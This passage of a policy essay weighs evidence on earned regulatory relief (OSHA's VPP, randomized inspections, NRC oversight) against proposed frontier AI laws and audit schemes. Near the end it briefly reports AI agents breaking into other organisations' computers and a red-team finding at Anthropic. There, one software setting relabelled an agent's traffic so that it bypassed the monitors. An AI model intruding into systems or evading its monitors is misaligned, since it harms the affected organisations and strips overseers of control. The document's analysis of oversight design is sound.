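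But a site needs a below-average injury rate to join the VPP and stay in it, so members would look safer than average even if the programme did nothing. The economist David Levine illustrated this in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). He imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the VPP's methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later, some firms have lower rates by chance, and only those can join. The new members have below-average rates, and their rates fell while they were preparing to join.

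Some arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. The average site with 100 workers in the earlier example expected 9 cases in three years and passed with 8 or fewer. Among such sites, the ones that pass have an average of

9 × P(7 or fewer) ÷ P(8 or fewer) = 9 × 0.324 ÷ 0.456 ≈ 6.4 cases

That is 29 per cent below the industry average, or more than half of the gap OSHA reports, and it comes entirely from luck.

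But the same sites would average 9 cases again in the next three years, because luck doesn't last. Many members have been in the VPP for a long time, so a gap this large and steady suggests that they really do have fewer injuries than their industries, or record fewer. The gap doesn't show whether they were already safer when they applied.

### The Gallup survey

In 2003, OSHA hired the Gallup Organization to study, among other things, how injury rates changed as sites prepared for and took part in the VPP. For *Evaluation of the Voluntary Protection Program*, Simon, Wells and Abraham (2005) invited all 834 federal sites on OSHA's list to fill in an online questionnaire. Of these, 283 completed it and 97 filled in part of it, a response rate of 46 per cent.

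| Years before approval | Sites reporting a TCIR | Average TCIR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 66 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 218 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 222 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 225 | 2.94 |

The average injury rate fell by more than half in the four years before approval. Gallup thought sites had started recording injuries more thoroughly at about the start of that period, which raised their rates, and had then become safer.

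The largest drop, from year 4 to year 3, coincides with a more than threefold increase in the number of sites reporting. Even if the 66 sites that reported for year 4 had not improved by year 3, an average rate of about 3.0 at the other 152 would have produced the same drop. Gallup's chart of year-to-year changes shows a slightly larger fall of 2.65 between those two years. That chart may include only sites that reported both years. If so, those sites did improve, but there were at most 66 of them.

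The fall from 4.00 to 2.94 over the last three years is more reliable, because the number of sites hardly changed. But OSHA used those years to decide whether to admit a site, so Levine's objection applies. Sites whose rates had risen would have been less likely to qualify, and Gallup surveyed only admitted sites.

GAO rejected the Gallup study in 2009 because only 34 per cent of sites had completed the questionnaire, nobody had checked their figures, and Gallup had not considered other influences on injury rates. Two-thirds of the report was about how members advised other companies, which does not measure their own safety. OSHA officials acknowledged the study's limitations but did not plan another, because they considered members' low injury rates the best measure of the programme's success.

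### What a fair test would need

GAO also found that OSHA had never compared VPP sites with similar sites outside the programme, and OSHA's evaluation for 2024 still compares them with industry averages. Levine told Congress that a fair comparison would have to include firms that adopted the VPP's methods but failed to qualify. OSHA would have trouble finding those firms now, since it returns or deletes a site's application when the site withdraws.

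OSHA could get better evidence by choosing by lottery which applicants to evaluate first, then comparing injuries at those sites with injuries at sites still waiting. Workers' compensation claims would be the best data to use, because applicants have a strong reason to leave injuries out of their own logs. The lottery would measure the effect of OSHA's evaluation and approval, but not of changes that sites made before applying.

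Until someone does this, the best evidence that the VPP improves sites comes from people who work at them. Employees at one site told GAO that several safety problems had been fixed after workers had tried for years to correct them. Others worried that sites would let their standards slip once OSHA had approved them. Smith and colleagues found in 2011 that OSHA staff were committed to the belief that the programme works.

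### Inspections by lottery

The effect of inspections is also hard to measure, because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. This makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Their injuries would also tend to fall afterwards without an inspection, since a bad year is usually followed by a more normal one.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In a *Science* paper, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the chosen firms with 409 others, pairing each with the closest available match in size from the same industry and part of California. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

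The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' OSHA logs. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to increase injuries when it has only improved the records.

The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than their partners, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a firm's chance of survival.

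The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms had been eligible for selection, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence as moderate. It added that inspectors had some freedom to skip firms on their list, some of which might be in the comparison group. But the two groups had similar injury records beforehand, which makes a large error less likely.

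### The federal trial

The same researchers later found truly random selection in an earlier version of OSHA's site-specific targeting plan. Each year OSHA collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed the 3,500 or so with the highest rates. A second list held roughly the next 7,000. When a local office couldn't inspect every site on a list, OSHA's software chose at random which ones it would visit, so the researchers knew which sites had been left out by chance.

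*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. It counts an injury as serious if it keeps someone off work.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the trial, gives a lower figure. Its review uses the analysis the researchers had committed in advance to doing, which covers four years instead of five. In that analysis, each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. The chance of seeing an effect at least that large if inspections did nothing was 7 per cent, so the foundation called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

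Much of the difference comes from sites that lost the draw but were inspected later. By the end of the period, inspectors had visited 78 per cent of the sites that won the draw and 28 per cent of those that lost, according to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. The lottery therefore changed the inspection outcome at only about half of the sites. Sites that won had about 3.5 per cent fewer serious injuries than sites that lost, which implies that each inspection reduced serious injuries by roughly 7 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is not adjusted for the later inspections of losing sites, so it is probably too low.

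Other evidence doesn't depend on the lottery. A site with an injury rate just above the cutoff for OSHA's list is much like a site just below it, but has a much higher chance of being inspected. Johnson and colleagues found that sites just above the cutoff had about 7 per cent fewer serious injuries the following year. Li and Singleton (2019) used a similar method in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and also found fewer injuries, with large effects compared with earlier research.

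Even on the foundation's lower figure, these inspections were good value. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues estimate that such an injury costs workers, employers and society about $54,000. The comparison leaves out what employers spent on repairs.

An inspection can also make a company's other sites safer. When OSHA inspected one site, the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites fell by 2.2 per cent on average, according to a Department of Labor summary of research on the same lottery. When inspections stop at a site in the VPP, the company's other sites may therefore lose some of this benefit.

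### The threat and the visit

Johnson and colleagues also looked at uninspected sites just above the cutoff. The chance of inspection rose by about 31 percentage points at the cutoff for the first list, yet these sites had no fewer injuries afterwards than sites just below it. On this evidence, inspections improve safety through the visit itself rather than the risk of one.

That would support earned relief, since an exempt site would lose little by ceasing to expect inspectors. But OSHA did not tell sites that they were on its list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to the higher risk of inspection. A VPP site, by contrast, knows that it is exempt and could relax as a result.

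A review of research by Canada's Institute for Work and Health also found mixed evidence that the threat of inspection reduces injuries, but strong evidence that citations and penalties do, according to Claims Journal (2015). VPP evaluations almost never lead to a penalty. A site must still repair a broken guardrail found during an evaluation, but the research doesn't show that the rest of the site will improve as much as it would after a fine.

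Small fines can help the businesses that pay them. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants fined less than $100 per worker later employed about 5 per cent more people than the unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Plants with larger fines were 70 per cent more likely to close.

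Watson suggests that managers sometimes overlook repairs that would pay for themselves, and that an inspector makes them do the work. If so, some exempt companies are missing useful advice. However, the study did not measure injuries, and the plants OSHA fined may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for.

### Whether the results apply to Star sites

The sites in the federal trial had far higher injury rates than Star sites. Those on the first list had an average DART rate of 12.8 and those on the second 7.0, when the national average was 2.3. OSHA's figures for 2024 imply that VPP sites outside construction had a rate of about 0.6, or fewer than two such injuries per site each year.

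If an inspection reduced injuries at a VPP site by the same 9 per cent, it would prevent about 0.8 injuries over five years, compared with 2.4 at a site in the trial. The true number is probably smaller, because an inspector should find less to correct at a well-run site. But a site that looks good only because it hides its injuries might benefit a lot from an inspection.

Without the exemption, OSHA would inspect about six of the 1,006 VPP sites a year, at its average pace of one inspection per workplace every 175 years. As a rough estimate based on the figures above, those six inspections might prevent about five injuries over the next five years, whereas six inspections of sites on the targeting lists might prevent about 14. OSHA would inspect many VPP sites more often than that because of their industries, but the comparison would be much the same. For ordinary injuries, sending inspectors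 elsewhere makes sense, provided that evaluating VPP sites doesn't use up the time saved.

Research on targeting supports the same conclusion. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many serious injuries each site would have and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA had chosen sites by their injury rates from two years earlier. It could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where the model predicted inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, puts the gain at up to 16,000 more injuries prevented over a decade on the same inspection budget.

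A scheme based on these predictions would not always exempt the sites that the VPP exempts. The model predicts the number of injuries, while the VPP uses injury rates, so a Star site with 3,000 workers could have more injuries to prevent than a dangerous workshop with 40. The predictions also use recent data about each site, whereas VPP status can be several years old.

None of this evidence applies to explosions at chemical sites, where an exemption could do the most harm. Of the 1,006 VPP sites, 277 handle enough dangerous chemicals to fall under OSHA's process safety standard. Their injury rates are even further below average than those of other members, but a low injury rate is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. The trial, which is the best evidence on inspection, measured injuries at sites that were mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes, and had far too few disasters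 to show whether inspections prevent them.

OSHA could learn more by inspecting a small random sample of Star sites each year. The violations inspectors found would soon show how well the VPP's own evaluations work, and after some years injury records would show whether the inspections had helped.

### Companies that report themselves

Environmental regulators have come closer to testing relief itself. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies look for their own violations and report them to the agency. Toffel and Jodi Short studied companies that did this and were then inspected less. According to Levine's testimony, their 2011 paper found that the policy improved compliance on average, and an earlier one found that it did not work in all circumstances.

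This suggests that regulators can sometimes watch an operator less without its performance getting worse. But the companies had chosen to report themselves, and they may have been the ones already trying hardest to comply. Levine also pointed out that the EPA had not promised them fewer inspections. A company that reported a violation still had to allow for a visit, whereas a VPP site has a written exemption.

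Industry schemes with less government involvement have done worse. Levine cites research that found no evidence that two such schemes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and ski resorts' Sustainable Slopes, improved environmental performance.

The EPA's Performance Track, which closed in 2009, was more like the VPP, since it rewarded facilities with good environmental records. Comparing its members with other facilities would have the same selection problem, because companies chose to apply and the agency chose which to admit.

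### Reactors without a comparison group

Sudden shutdowns and serious findings have fallen since 2000, which shows that American reactors have become safer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ROP. The NRC moved every operating plant to the new system on the same day, so no reactors remained under the old one for comparison. Equipment, management and the industry's own reviews were also changing at the time.

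Comparing reactors in different columns doesn't show whether supplemental inspection works either, because the NRC gives it to reactors that have just had a bad result. Findings worse than green are so rare that most reactors in Column 2 would have a clean following year without the extra inspection, so their recovery doesn't prove that the inspection works.

The NRC could use its new three-year cycle for engineering inspections to test what inspections add. If it chose at random which plants to inspect each year, it could compare recently inspected plants with those still waiting. With so few plants and so few serious findings, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence than the NRC has now.

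### How strong the evidence is

The best-designed studies all concern inspection at dangerous workplaces. The evidence that a rating makes an operator safer comes from much weaker comparisons.

| Evidence, strongest design first | What it compares | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lottery (Johnson and colleagues) | Sites that won or lost a random draw | 4 to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries per inspection | Covers only sites with high injury rates |
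| Inspection cutoffs (Johnson and colleagues) | Sites just above and just below the cutoff | About 7 per cent fewer serious injuries the next year | Applies only to sites near the cutoff |
| California inspections (Levine and colleagues) | Randomly chosen firms and matched firms | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries | The researchers did not know which firms were in the draw |
| Self-reporting to the EPA (Toffel and Short) | Companies that reported their own violations | Better compliance on average | Companies chose whether to report |
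| Gallup survey (Simon and colleagues) | VPP sites in the years before approval | Falling injury rates | Leaves out sites that failed to qualify |
| Reactor trends since 2000 | The whole fleet over time | Fewer shutdowns and serious findings | No comparison group |
| VPP annual figures (OSHA) | Members and their industries' averages | Injury rates about half the average | A low rate is a condition of membership |

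## What oversight frontier AI developers could be relieved of

OSHA can exempt a VPP site from routine inspections, and the NRC can cut a reactor's baseline inspection hours, because both agencies already inspect routinely. No state law on frontier AI provides for similar inspections. Developers have to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and the first compulsory audits start in 2028. A regulator that wanted to reward a well-run developer today would have very little oversight to reduce.

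### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year.

California's governor approved *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in the technical document it already publishes with the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

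Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. But nobody visits to check compliance, so the state depends on the developer's reports and on employees, whom the law protects if they disclose a serious danger. OSHA depends on much the same sources at a VPP site between reviews.

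New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

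Large developers must also tell New York's Department of Financial Services who owns them and whom to contact. They pay a fee to cover the department's costs, which the law calls an "assessment", according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new office in the department can make rules, so New York may add to these duties. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

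Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls for doing so. Neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

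The Illinois audit is the first routine outside check that a state could relax for developers with good records. Illinois could, for instance, let a developer with three clean audits wait two years before the next one. The law instead requires an audit every year, regardless of past results. In New York and Illinois, a developer's record matters only if it breaks the law again, because repeat violations carry larger fines.

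### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

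The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, for example if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied. It has no set schedule for doing either. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If it succeeds, it is exempt from the extra duties because of the model's characteristics, regardless of how well the company behaves.

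The EU's code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that developers can sign, comes closest to earned relief. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and could consider their adherence when setting fines. Developers that don't sign may get more requests for information and model access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

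A developer can get this lighter treatment just by signing, before it has shown that it keeps its promises, whereas OSHA evaluates a site before admitting it to the VPP.

| Law | Routine outside check | Maximum fine | What a developer's record changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | No set reward or increase |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher fines for repeat violations |
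| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher fines for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | None on a fixed schedule | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if higher | Fewer requests for developers that follow the code |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, 300 times the most an American state could charge for a first violation. A promise of leniency could therefore be worth a lot of money in Europe but almost nothing in California.

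### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add much more routine scrutiny. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
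| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | A public framework, a yearly audit, and a summary every three months of the risks from the company's own use of its models |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Assessment by a licensed private verifier at least every six months |

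In the yearly audit, as in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model may carry more risk.

A round of verification would take about a month:

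1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate.
4. The developer sends the verifier's opinion and a summary of the findings to Commerce within 30 days of receiving the report.

Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident or to check whether a developer has made promised corrections. The verifier could report more often than every six months if the risks warranted it. This is a little like the NRC's system in that everyone in the tier gets a minimum level of scrutiny, with more when something goes wrong. But the bill has no ratings or equivalent of the action matrix, so a developer could not tell in advance what a bad report would lead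 to.

No clause in the bill reduces a developer's duties because of a good record, but one could let officials do so. A large developer must summarise the risks of its internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it proposes and Commerce accepts. Commerce could agree to a yearly summary from a company it trusted. The bill does not require Commerce to give a reason, and GAO criticised OSHA for this kind of unexplained favour in its handling of deaths at VPP sites.

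Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry heavy fines of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order the developer to stop using or developing it, at first for up to 45 days. Breaking that order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

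The most disputed part would stop states from imposing their own duties in the same areas. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As drafted, the ban has no delayed start, but developers would get at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the ban overrides existing state laws at once, developers could have fewer duties during that year than they have now.

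### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

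Evaluators would need no licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator has little reason to pick a strict one.

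To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The court would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

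The draft offers no reward for a good evaluation. It protects all developers equally from having a model blocked, whatever their evaluators have found. In that respect it is closer to the NRC's fleet-wide cut in inspection than to OSHA's VPP.

Hashim thinks parts of the draft improve on the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on AI that carries out AI research. Anthropic told Politico that the bill reflects policies it has promoted since June. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

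In its June proposal, Anthropic asked for fines that rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. As in New York and Illinois, developers would pay more for a bad record but would not face less scrutiny for a good one.

### Two meanings of "tiered"

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill's requirements as "tiered", meaning that they depend on the developer's size. The NRC also uses tiers, but it assigns reactors to its five columns based on their performance.

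Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. That argument could support either kind of tier, but the two kinds treat developers very differently.

Suppose two companies have each spent $12 billion on AI development in three years. The first earned $6 billion in that time and has never had a safety incident. The second earned $4 billion and has had its models stolen twice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first needs a verifier's report every six months and the second needs none. Commerce could not order a special assessment of the second company after the thefts, because that power covers only very large developers. The second company would still have its yearly audit and could receive an emergency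 order.

The first company could be released from verification only by shrinking, however well it behaved. OSHA's exemption for small employers also doesn't depend on conduct.

Size tiers make sense because a small company may not be able to afford a verifier. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that spent $20 billion on models for its own use but earned less than $50 million would not count as large under the bill. It would be exempt from the duties on framework, audit and internal use, even though the bill specifically aims to cover risks from internal use.

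Anthropic (2026) avoids this problem in its June proposal, which covers companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Tiers can also depend on what a model can do. The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of its capabilities, and Anthropic notes that dangerous models may take less of it to train as methods improve. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so covering dangerous models that fell below it would require a new law.

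A capability tier, like a size tier, depends on how much harm a developer could do, while a conduct tier depends on how well the developer controls that danger. OSHA uses both kinds of tier at chemical plants. A plant falls under the process safety standard because of the chemicals it holds, and it can earn Star status by managing them well.

Sorting developers into tiers by conduct also requires a record for each company. Starting in 2027, California will publish incident reports only as anonymous totals, and the FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress would do the same. Officials would know which developer had which incident, but outsiders could not check whether a favourable rating was fair, as they can with a reactor's NRC rating. The bill's audit and verification reports would be public, though developers could remove sensitive parts.

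### Legal protection for certified developers

A few proposals would reward a good rating, mostly by protecting the developer in court. The best known is California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

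A developer would have lost this protection if the private organisation withdrew its certificate. The attorney general could also have ended an organisation's approval, for instance if it was no longer independent of the industry. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

A certified developer would get more scrutiny than an uncertified one, so this differs from the earned relief that OSHA and the NRC offer. The reward comes only after something has gone wrong. It could be a strong incentive, since a single lawsuit over a disaster might cost far more than any fine in the state laws. But anyone injured by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had done a poor job.

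The FRONTIER Act uses a similar system of private verifiers but gives the legal protection to the verifiers instead. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe later caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct leading to death or serious injury. The verifier must hold a licence at the time of the assessment, but it would keep the protection if it lost the licence afterwards. The developer would get no immunity, even if the verifier's report was favourable.

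Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. OSHA makes this kind of threat to the VPP site itself, but here it would fall on the company that checks the developer.

The RISE Act of 2025, a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical documentation and keep it up to date, but they would not need a good safety record. The bill concerns ordinary professional mistakes more than catastrophes, and Congress has not passed it.

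### Private regulators in competition

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed using private organisations more broadly. The government would set the required level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them, but could choose which.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. One might find that it could safely visit some developers less often and charge them less. Relief would then be the regulator's business decision, and a developer could lose it if its regulator found a problem or the government withdrew the regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't keep up with the technology.

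Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill's private verifiers for similar reasons, citing industry specialists' expertise and greater capacity. The bill would license verifiers, let developers choose between them, and have GAO report each year on whether the market was competitive and independent of the industry. It would not create a full regulatory market, because Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

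Competition can also make regulators worse, because developers may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. Bullock raises this objection to Anthropic's draft. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing to prevent this, but Anthropic's draft leaves it out. The threat to revoke a licence may also be weak if there are only two or three verifiers, since Commerce would then have nobody to take over the work.

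### Grades of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and elsewhere, proposes four "AI assurance levels". Level 1, the lowest, is an audit over a limited period. At level 4, auditors would check a company continuously and could detect attempts to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

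These levels describe how thorough an audit is, so a company at level four has been examined most closely but hasn't necessarily performed best. A regulator could still use them to decide on relief, for example by waiting longer before the next audit if a developer passed a thorough one. Passing a brief audit would justify much less trust. Brundage and colleagues do not propose the levels for this purpose, and the higher levels require methods that auditors have not yet developed and far more access to secret information than companies usually give outsiders.

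Writers who look to nuclear regulation as a model for AI have mostly focused on creating strong oversight. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared how governments and private companies divide auditing work in several high-risk industries. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety. With a staff of that size, a government could set a baseline level of inspection for every frontier developer, then reduce it for the best of them.

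## Whether tiered oversight could work for frontier AI

No government yet rates frontier developers by their conduct. The case for doing so can still draw on the events of 2026, when outside evaluators began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.)

### The case for rewarding careful developers

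Few people can test frontier AI, so each week they spend at a careful company leaves less time for careless ones. In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment from inside a frontier developer. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

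Testing also delays a careful developer's releases. If a company earns $10 billion a year and a new model would raise that by a tenth, a two-week delay costs about $38 million. Avoiding that delay could therefore be a much stronger incentive than the fines in the state laws, and could be worth far more to a developer than the VPP exemption is to an ordinary site.

Several writers would let a developer's behaviour affect how the state treats it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills expects companies to cooperate more if being forthcoming can earn them "lighter-touch oversight". In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) would protect developers that opt in to private certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse. He would judge the company rather than the model, because developers adjust their models almost weekly.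 The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also favours looking at everything a developer does, including how it guards its algorithmic secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders.

In 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share data with the federal government in exchange for relief from 781 proposed state bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. This relief would not have been earned, because the whole private sector would have received it, including companies with bad records.

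A shortage of evaluators is a weaker argument for tiered oversight of frontier AI than the shortage of inspectors is at OSHA, because there are few companies to watch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts three to six frontier AI companies in the United States. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important bank groups. Supervising five AI developers at the same level would take 75 to 100 people. At $500,000 per person, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the developers' combined revenue if each earned $5 billion.

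An AI regulator could monitor every frontier developer all year, whereas OSHA has to leave most workplaces uninspected. But finding a hundred people with the right skills might take years, so the regulator would have good reason not to waste their time.

### Nothing like core-damage risk

The NRC can compare a broken pump with a faulty valve by how much each adds to the yearly risk of core damage. The LessWrong essay points out that there is no agreed way to measure how safe an AI model is. Current attempts to measure this each cover part of the problem.

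The FRONTIER Act uses the same severity thresholds as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds don't provide a way to estimate how likely such an event is.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much harm they will tolerate and require developers to prove that they stay within the limit. Developers would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. But somebody has to judge whether the argument is right, and two experts could read the same safety case and disagree about the risk by a factor of ten.

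Developers' own thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, has placed its two latest Astra models at its "Critical" level for hacking ability. But a capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can misuse, so capability alone isn't an adequate rating either.

Five developers with three clean years each have a combined record of only 15 developer-years, which is far too short to show that a disaster is unlikely.

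Supporters can reply that bank supervisors mainly judge how well a bank manages its risks and leave the risks themselves to the bank. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference presentation on bank research, reports that on-site examiners learn things that public figures leave out. An AI regulator could similarly inspect how well developers manage risk. At Anthropic, for example, METR's evaluator found that changing one software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors completely. Faults like that are easy to verify once found. A developer that has few of them and fixes them within days is better run than one that has many.

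This is a good reply about ranking, since a regulator could probably work out which of five developers has the best controls. But the bank comparison doesn't help decide whether those controls are good enough to go untested. Many banks have collapsed, so supervisors can compare their old ratings with what happened, and AI regulators have no similar record. OSHA's review of Valero's refinery is also a discouraging precedent.

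### How fast a rating goes out of date

OSHA can go up to five years between reviews of a Star site. That is tolerable at a warehouse whose operations change little in that time, but it would be too long for frontier AI because the models change faster.

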